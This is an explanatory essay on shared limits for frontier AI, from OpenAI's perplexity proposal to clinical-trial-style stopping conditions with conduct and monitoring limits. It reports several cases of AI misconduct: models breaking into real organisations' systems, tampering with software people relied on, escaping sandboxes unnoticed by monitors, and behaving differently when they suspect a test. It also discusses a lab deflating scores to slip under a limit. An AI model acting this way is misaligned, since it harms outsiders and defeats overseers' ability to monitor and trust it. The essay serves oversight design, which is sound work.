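OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the first of these proposals on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the text-prediction score that engineers already use to track pre-training, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Labs would adopt "common limits" on this score and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limit would serve as a stopping condition and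 the milestone as the restart condition.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed shared limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They were concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

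In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports Altman and Brockman's proposal that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. They said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

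### What perplexity measures

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, a tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (p₁, p₂ and so on, up to pₙ) and combines them:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

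Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second time. The inverses are 2 and 8, their product is 16, and the square root of 16 is 4, which is the model's score. Its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 1.

OpenAI published the logarithm of this number, which researchers call cross-entropy loss. A perfect model would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8.

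Converting these scores back into probabilities requires the base of the logarithm. Researchers normally use natural logarithms for loss, as ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity*, a glossary entry, explains. If OpenAI followed that convention, its scores mean the following:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
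| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | More than about 45% |

The average here is a geometric mean, which a few very bad guesses can pull down sharply. With base-2 logarithms, the percentages would be about 50, 53 and 57.

The improvement from 37% to 45% took several years of work, and it compounds because it applies to every token. Over 100 tokens, a model that scores 0.80 gives the correct text about 180 million times the probability that GPT-3.5 gives it.

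Pachocki chose this measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress a huge amount of text. Compressing text is equivalent to predicting it, since a program that can guess most of a document needs to store only the corrections. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

### Why a lab might choose it

According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A mathematics test can't show further improvement once a model answers every question correctly, but perplexity can keep falling for much longer.

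Labs can also measure loss early. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A limit on loss could stop a model's development before the lab teaches it to write software or use tools, when it is probably less able to cause harm.

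The published scores also show how quickly labs could reach a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Both work at METR, which tested OpenAI's monitoring. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If labs had set a limit 0.05 below their best model's score, they would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old pace, but would need about four months at the new one.

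The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured its models produced the bend in the curve. The test text is code, and developers now train their models on more code. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the software researcher Sebastian Raschka reads the scores more simply, as evidence that pre-training still brings improvements.

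### Progress that a limit on perplexity would miss

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reasoning through a problem before answering. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason in this way. These omissions are serious because both have driven much of the recent progress.

To show this, Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's own models with Anthropic's overall capability scores, which appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article.

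| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Labs that had agreed on a perplexity limit in 2023 could have kept to it and still made most of that progress.

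Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. It compares the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. So about half of the progress (52%, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in perplexity.

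If the same is true of the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies exactly to them, and a real cap would probably slow progress by less, because labs would move staff and computers from pre-training to whatever the cap did not cover. But he notes that halving the speed is better than not slowing progress at all, and that half speed might be the right speed.

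Kaplan worries that a limit on the safer stage of training could push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

### Whether labs could compare their scores

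A shared limit needs scores that are comparable across labs, but Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores depend on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens. The notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* add that a developer can lower a model's perplexity just by changing the size of its vocabulary.

If one model splits a 400-character file into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 90. If another splits the file into 80 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.10, its total is 88, so it predicted the file slightly better despite its higher loss per token. Comparisons within OpenAI's own chart may have this problem, because OpenAI changed how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published scores do not correct for the change.

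Testers can fix this weakness fairly simply by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. In the example, the first model would score 0.225 per character and the second 0.220. Ivanov used scores that do not depend on how each model splits text.

The choice of text is harder to settle. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code, from Reddit forums to particular programming languages. They built it because a good score on one kind of text does not guarantee a good score on others. But when Ivanov tested models on mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material, the choice of mixture made little difference to his findings. Scores on single datasets agreed less well, so a shared test should use a mixture.

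Somebody also has to keep the test text secret. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which rivals can't see. If rivals had that code, they could train on it, and their scores would no longer measure how well their models handle new text. An independent body could hold a private collection and test every lab's models on it, but labs would have to let that body run their unreleased models.

A lab that wanted to stay under a limit would be more likely to make its model's score worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that appear in the text. Kaplan thinks a lab could change its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, for example by leaving one type of code out of pre-training and teaching it to the model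 later. This would make a safety limit harder to enforce, since an inspector would have to show that the lab had made its model look weaker than it was.

Even an honest perplexity score depends on how much probability a model gives the right tokens, not just on how often its top guess is right. Suppose two models each predict ten tokens. The first always gives the right token 51% and a wrong one 49%, so its top guess is always right. The second gives the right token 99% nine times, but on the tenth it gives it only 40% and prefers a wrong one. Despite this mistake, the second model has a much lower perplexity (1.11 compared with 1.96) because it is more confident when it is right. A mathematical proof from 2026 shows that, for one class of transformers (the design behind most language models), a model that predicts some text accurately and confidently must also have very low perplexity on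 some other text that it gets wrong.

The proof shows that such text exists, but not that it is common. It is therefore a good reason to avoid treating perplexity as a measure of accuracy, but a weak objection to using it to follow broad trends. The missing gains from reinforcement learning matter far more to the proposal.

### Perplexity and monitoring

Perplexity may still be useful for setting a limit on danger, because it seems to be related to how easily people can monitor a model. Many reasoning models write out their thoughts, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read these for signs of trouble. Developers have less to read when a model can do hard tasks without writing anything down.

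draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI has already published how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can do in this way, and draganover wants every frontier lab to do the same.

If that relationship holds, labs could use it to set the first limit. They could choose the longest task they are willing to let a model do unobserved, and put the limit at the perplexity where models become able to do it. The same evidence suggests a lab should not pass the limit merely because it has become better at reading chains of thought, since the next model may need them less.

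### The proposal and the four questions

OpenAI's proposal answers only part of the first question. Labs would measure perplexity, but they have not agreed on which text to use, how to make comparisons or what else to measure. Altman and Brockman want limits on superintelligence relative to people, but perplexity doesn't measure how a model compares with people. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.7 could be better or worse than most lawyers, and finding out which would require a different kind of test.

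Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Nobody has said how good monitoring would have to be before labs could move past a limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

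That criticism is true of the current text, but a bit harsh, since OpenAI presented the proposal as a starting point. The Seoul commitments of 2024 let each company choose its own measure, and OpenAI's proposal would at least give companies a common one. It also came with data that could help competitors, which most calls for cooperation don't offer.

### Responses from labs, researchers and governments

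Kaplan replied on 4 December. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026.

He proposed to track three other things alongside loss:

- how capable a model is after all its training
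- how well it can evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Kaplan's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. He wants to prevent this without human oversight. His measures relate more directly to that danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to standardise. For example, a lab could measure how much AI speeds up its research by asking staff how much time they save or by counting finished experiments, and the two methods could give very different numbers.

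Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has his own plan for pacing AI development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its main principles, including required risk assessments, audits, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and outside evaluators who work inside the labs with employee-like access. These evaluators would help fill the largest gap in OpenAI's proposal, since they could see both a model's scores and how the lab produced them.

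Independent researchers mostly welcomed the data but were more divided about the limit. In Mowshowitz's collection of responses, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A colleague of hers who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone. Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much AI contributes to building models and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

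The American government had stated its position two months earlier, on 29 September, when six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

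Altman argued that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals, because the signatories had agreed to develop safety standards. But a company that ignored a perplexity limit would not be breaking the law. Altman had also asked for shared standards at the United Nations Security Council in September, so OpenAI has at least taken the idea to people who could make it binding. Until they do, competition law may be an obstacle, since it often forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Labs might reduce the legal risk by adopting the limits individually, which is how Kaplan describes the proposal.

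### Caps on computing power

Governments could instead limit the number of calculations a lab uses to train a model. An outsider can estimate that number from how many chips the lab uses, their speed and how long they run, without seeing the model. Governments can also apply this limit before training begins, whereas a lab learns a model's perplexity only by training it.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote a draft international agreement along these lines in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Countries would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was used.

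The two limits support each other. Sixteen H100s running at about 40% of their top speed would need around five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small group with a hidden cluster of that size could not quickly train a banned model. The draft also sets a lower cap for post-training and bans research that could lead to superintelligence by more efficient methods.

It needs that ban because computing power is an unreliable guide to ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that they included models that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10²⁶, the figure California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model, would not have stopped them.

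The proposed cap of 10²⁴ calculations is a hundred times lower and would stop much more, but governments would have to keep lowering it as researchers find ways to do more with fewer calculations. In the 1990s, by contrast, officials had to keep raising the American export-control threshold. Perplexity captures these improvements better, since it reflects gains from more efficient pre-training as well as from more chips. Both measures miss some of what a model gains from reasoning when it is used.

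The agreement's biggest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. The United States and China would each have to let inspectors into data centres it considers vital to its security.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

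The statement consists mainly of a restart condition that depends on people's opinions rather than on measurements of the machines. A government could check public support with a referendum or repeated polls, although the statement doesn't say how large a majority would be enough. Scientific consensus is harder to check, because somebody has to choose which scientists to ask. Lab employees know the newest models best but have a stake in building the next one, so a survey of them could give a very different answer from a survey of university researchers.

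It is also unclear when the ban would apply. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A lab could claim that its next model will fall short of this, and an inspector might be unable to disprove the claim until the lab had built the model. The ban would therefore need a limit that applies earlier and is based on something measurable, such as computing power or perplexity.

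| | OpenAI's proposal | Model international agreement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Perplexity and other scores | Calculations used in training, and chips | Scientific opinion and public support |
| What result counts? | No limit set yet | 10²⁴ operations for a training run | No survey result or majority set |
| Who verifies it? | Nobody named | International inspectors | Nobody named |
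| What follows? | The lab waits for better monitoring, but faces no penalty for going ahead | A ban on larger runs, with action by member countries against violators | The ban stays in force |

The model agreement is the most complete because it was written as a treaty. The statement is only a few lines long and was written so that many people with different politics could sign it, but it addresses whether people want superintelligence at all, which a test score can't answer. Altman and Brockman also wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they did not say how society would decide or whether OpenAI would wait for the decision.

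## How a checkable stopping condition could be written

Doctors who run clinical trials often have to decide whether to stop a trial before it is finished. If they stop too late, patients may die on the worse treatment, and if they stop too early, they may recommend a drug that doesn't work. Medical researchers have therefore spent decades working out when to look at the results, who should look, and how strong the evidence has to be to justify stopping. An AI lab could borrow much of this work. The large difference is that an AI model, unlike a tumour, can pick up signs that it is being tested.

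### Three reasons to stop a trial

A large clinical trial usually assigns patients at random to a new treatment or a standard one. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes how an outside committee, often called a data and safety monitoring board, reviews the results during the trial. Its members take no part in designing or running the trial. They and one statistician see each group's results, and everyone else should hear only the board's recommendations.

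The board can recommend stopping because the treatment clearly works, because the trial is unlikely to show anything (futility), or because the treatment is doing harm. Ciolino and colleagues give an example of each. An AGI program could stop on the same three grounds.

| Trial | Reason for stopping | Patients planned | Patients enrolled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blood clots after a stroke, in Brazil | Benefit | 690 | 221 | Patients who had the procedure were less disabled after 90 days |
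| Intensive control of blood sugar after a stroke | Futility | 1,400 | 1,151 | 20.5% did well with intensive treatment and 21.6% with standard treatment |
| Atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease | Harm | 1,650 | 557 | Blood tests showed signs of serious liver problems |

Researchers set numerical boundaries for benefit and futility. The futility boundary is often based on a forecast, with the board considering stopping if the trial's predicted chance of success falls below 10% or 20%. Harm is harder to reduce to one number, because patients may accept a risk from a drug that could save their lives but not from one that does little for them. A board therefore weighs harm against benefit and can recommend a temporary pause while researchers find out whether the treatment caused the harm.

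Researchers immediately stopped giving patients atabecestat but followed them for another six months. A lab that halts a model could likewise keep the records and continue to study what went wrong.

### Why researchers set the boundaries beforehand

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports on a survey in which 22 of 38 cancer trials had no stopping rules, although more than half of the organisers surveyed were checking their results every four to six months.

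Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Researchers usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the two treatments were equally good. By convention, they call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a single test of two equally good treatments gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Pocock calculated that the false-alarm rate rises to 8% with two looks at the data, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With a thousand looks, it is 53%.

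Five separate experiments would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The rate for five looks at one trial is lower because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones.

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the false-alarm rate for the whole trial stays at 5%. Pocock's method uses the same boundary at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with an extremely strict boundary and relaxes it as data accumulate.

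| Look | Share of the data | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien-Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.0158 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0158 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0158 | 0.041 |

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the formula for the O'Brien-Fleming figures. Statisticians measure the gap between two treatments in standard errors, which account for sample size. With five looks, the gap at look k must be at least 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors, which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. Pocock's boundary is about 2.41 at every look.

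Pocock applied his method to data from a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. By the fifth analysis, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients on one combination and 53% on the other, with a p-value of about 0.039. This was above his boundary of 0.0158, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. But it was just below the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 0.041, so researchers who chose between the methods after seeing the data could have declared a difference or not, as they preferred.

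Ciolino and colleagues advise boards to treat stopping boundaries as guidelines and to consider other evidence, such as new results from related trials. But a board that departs from a boundary does so knowing what the researchers had promised, and its members don't profit from the drug.

### Three conditions for an imaginary program

Suppose a lab is training a model to do AI research, and copies of the model already work as agents on the lab's computers. The lab could write three conditions before the next training run: a conduct limit, a monitoring limit and a project limit. The drafts below are illustrative, and their numbers are not recommendations.

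| | Conduct limit | Monitoring limit | Project limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Tasks in which the model takes an action outside its written permissions, counted from complete logs | Staged violations that the lab's monitors fail to catch when testers tell the model to hide them | Spending, the date, and results on 20 unpublished research problems |
| Value | A fourth violation in any block of 30,000 tasks, or one confirmed violation that affects an outsider | More than 10 missed out of 1,000 | $20 billion spent or 31 December 2029, whichever comes first, with fewer than 10 problems solved |
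| Judge | An outside institute with direct access to the logs | The same institute, which keeps the staged violations secret | A panel of researchers with no stake in the lab, and an outside auditor for the spending |
| Consequence | Training and internal use of the model stop within a day | Training and internal use stop, except for work on monitoring | The project closes, and its staff and chips go to other work |
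| Restart condition | The institute confirms that the lab has fixed the cause, then the model completes 30,000 new test tasks without a violation | Monitors catch all of 300 new staged violations | None; a new project needs a new case and new money |

Each draft includes answers to the four questions that make a criterion checkable, and specifies the conditions for lifting the halt. The lab's contract with the institute would have to make the consequence binding. Otherwise the institute could only advise, as a trial's board does.

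The choice of judge is the biggest change from existing safety frameworks, in which the companies have the final decision. It also changes who sees the evidence. In a clinical trial, the board sees results that the trial's organisers don't, whereas a frontier lab has all the data and decides how much to show outsiders and how much they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to withhold information that could speed up rivals' work, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them. Under the drafted conditions, the institute could keep the logs confidential as long as it had the power to call a halt and to announce that it had done so.

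A vague value can cause trouble even if the judge has good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. If a halt had depended on that threshold, the two organisations might have spent weeks arguing about whether the halt applied.

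### Working out the conduct limit

The conduct limit allows at most 1 violation in 10,000 tasks. Three violations in 30,000 tasks is exactly the limit, so the fourth triggers a halt.

Under this rule, checking repeatedly within a block doesn't add false halts, because the count of violations can only go up. If an hourly check finds a fourth violation, a single check at the end of the block would find it too. A model that breaks the rules once in 100,000 tasks would trigger a false halt in about 0.03% of blocks, while one that breaks them once in 3,000 tasks would trigger a halt in 99%.

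During normal work, the institute needs evidence that the rate is too high, but the restart condition puts the burden of proof on the lab. After a halt, the lab must show that the rate is low enough, and a short run of good behaviour can't establish that.

Suppose the true rate is p, and the tasks are independent of one another. The chance of completing n tasks without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that could plausibly produce a clean record, set this chance to 5%. The answer is very close to 3/n:

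(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 tasks without a failure, the lab can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the lab needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. By the same rule, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a death to demonstrate Apollo's "three nines" (99.9%) for crew safety, but it flew only eleven Apollo crews.

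Thirty thousand tasks is a lot for a person but not for a frontier lab. If each took an hour and the lab ran a thousand at a time, the test would take 30 hours.

A good model can still fail the test. The lab could reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows one violation. Completing about 47,400 tasks with no more than one violation gives the same 95% confidence as completing 30,000 with none.

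| Model's true violation rate | Chance of failing with 30,000 tasks, none allowed | Chance of failing with 47,400 tasks, one allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 0.1% |

The lab has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it planned for 30,000 tasks, saw one violation and then extended the test to 47,400, a model exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the lab tested five separately retrained versions, all exactly at the limit, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed. The restart condition should therefore cap the number of attempts or require a longer test after each failure.

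The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the trials are independent. A lab could run 300 different tasks a hundred times each and report 30,000 trials. If the model's behaviour depended mostly on the task, the lab would have learned little more than it could from 300 trials, and the upper bound would be closer to 1 in 100. The institute would need to write a wide range of tasks, including some in which breaking the rules would help the model succeed.

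The lab also has to detect the violations. If its monitors detect only half of them, it needs 60,000 apparently clean tasks to support the same claim, and more if the missed violations are the ones the model hid best.

### What to count

Anthropic's searches of its own records show how much a count of incidents depends on which records are included. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, covering a much wider range of work, and found the same four cases and nothing else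 as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. Both rates are well below 1 in 10,000, so a conduct limit based only on that threshold would have allowed the work to continue after Claude had broken into real organisations. The lab could also lower the rate by adding millions of harmless tasks to the total.

The drafted condition addresses this by defining the block of tasks in advance and by making a single confirmed violation against an outsider enough to trigger a halt.

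A limit of 1 in 10,000 may also be too generous for a lab that uses agents heavily. A lab whose agents did a million tasks a day could have nearly a hundred violations a day and stay within the limit. Most might be trivial, such as opening a file in the wrong folder, but the lab would need a lower limit for dangerous actions.

At the other extreme, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge in July 2026 that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, which is about 2,000 times the drafted limit. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking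 were off, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary work. Still, 43 runs were enough to find the problem, far fewer than 30,000.

### Monitoring as a limit of its own

The conduct limit is only as reliable as the monitors that detect violations, so the lab needs a separate condition for when those monitors stop working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. At AISI, they found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

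*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes tests in which AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

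These results would be far outside the drafted monitoring limit, though they come from a harsher test. The tested version was a pre-release model with its safeguards off, and a monitor that also read its reasoning might have caught more. The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. Counting the refusals makes the limit easier to pass and a warning less likely, so the condition has to say whether to count them. It also has to specify the sandbox, the monitor and the mix of easy and hard violations, since AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

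AISI also measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed only six-minute problems. A lab could use this measure as an early warning and start the full monitoring test whenever a new model passes, say, ten minutes. The measure would be more directly tied to monitoring than a perplexity limit, although the lab would still have to train the model before measuring it.

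The restart condition requires 300 new staged violations because catching 300 without a miss shows that the miss rate is below 1%. The violations must be new because the lab might otherwise fix its monitors to catch only the ones it had already seen.

### Ending a project that has not worked

The project limit covers failure, which the labs' safety frameworks leave out. The imaginary lab's goal resembles OpenAI's plan to automate its own research by March 2028, but it comes with a test. A panel chooses 20 research problems with no published answers and judges solutions without knowing whether a person or the model wrote them. The panel would also need to decide in advance what counts as solving each problem.

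The draft uses a fixed end date instead of the kind of forecast that trial boards often use to judge futility. Using a forecast to decide whether to stop is risky for ambitious projects. A board using the usual 10% to 20% boundary might well have recommended cancelling Apollo in 1963, when NASA's internal estimate of its chances was about 1 in 10.

A fixed limit can also end a project just before it would have succeeded. The lab could reduce that risk by letting the same team apply for a new project, as Atom Computing did after DARPA dropped it. The team would need to explain what had changed and persuade whoever controls the money. Ciolino and colleagues recommend non-binding futility rules for a similar reason, that new information may justify continuing. But if the lab's managers could extend their own deadline, there would be no real limit, so someone else should decide whether to extend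 it.

People will argue more about the 20 problems than about the budget or the date, but at least they will be arguing about particular solutions rather than whether a machine is generally intelligent.

### When the model suspects a test

Many drug trials are blinded, which means patients don't know whether they are taking the new drug or a placebo. This stops their expectations from affecting the results. Labs have trouble blinding a model that can recognise a test.

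In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines an Anthropic measure of how often a judge linked a model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The judge did so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how much to discount the model's good results.

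This could greatly affect the conduct limit. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one 96% of the time. Only 1,200 of the 30,000 clean tasks would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its misconduct rate in those conditions would be 3/1,200, or 1 in 400, which is 25 times the limit. The lab would need 750,000 test tasks to bring the bound back down to the limit, and even that assumes the model is as likely to suspect a test on the most tempting tasks as on any others.

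A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an attack from the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to reach its goal by tampering with software that real people relied on. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

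They advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. A lab could not then dismiss a violation on the grounds that the model "knew" it was in a test. A failed test is therefore a good reason to start a halt, but a clean result is a weaker reason to end one, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

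Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed whether Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

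METR's doubt is a serious problem for any condition that requires an expert to certify a model as safe, because an expert who would reach the same verdict about a dangerous model adds little protection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove.

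A partial answer is for the lab to test the institute. It could give the institute several models, including one it had secretly trained to misbehave, and see whether the institute picked that one out. If the institute failed, the lab and the public would know not to rely on its approval, but passing would show only that it can find the kinds of misbehaviour the lab knows how to create.

### Triggers that don't rely on clean tests

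A halt triggered by a real incident is least affected by the problem. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, it doesn't matter whether the model thought the hospital was simulated, and the hospital can confirm the attack without access to the lab. But an attack may go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's fourth case did, and the condition applies only after something has gone wrong.

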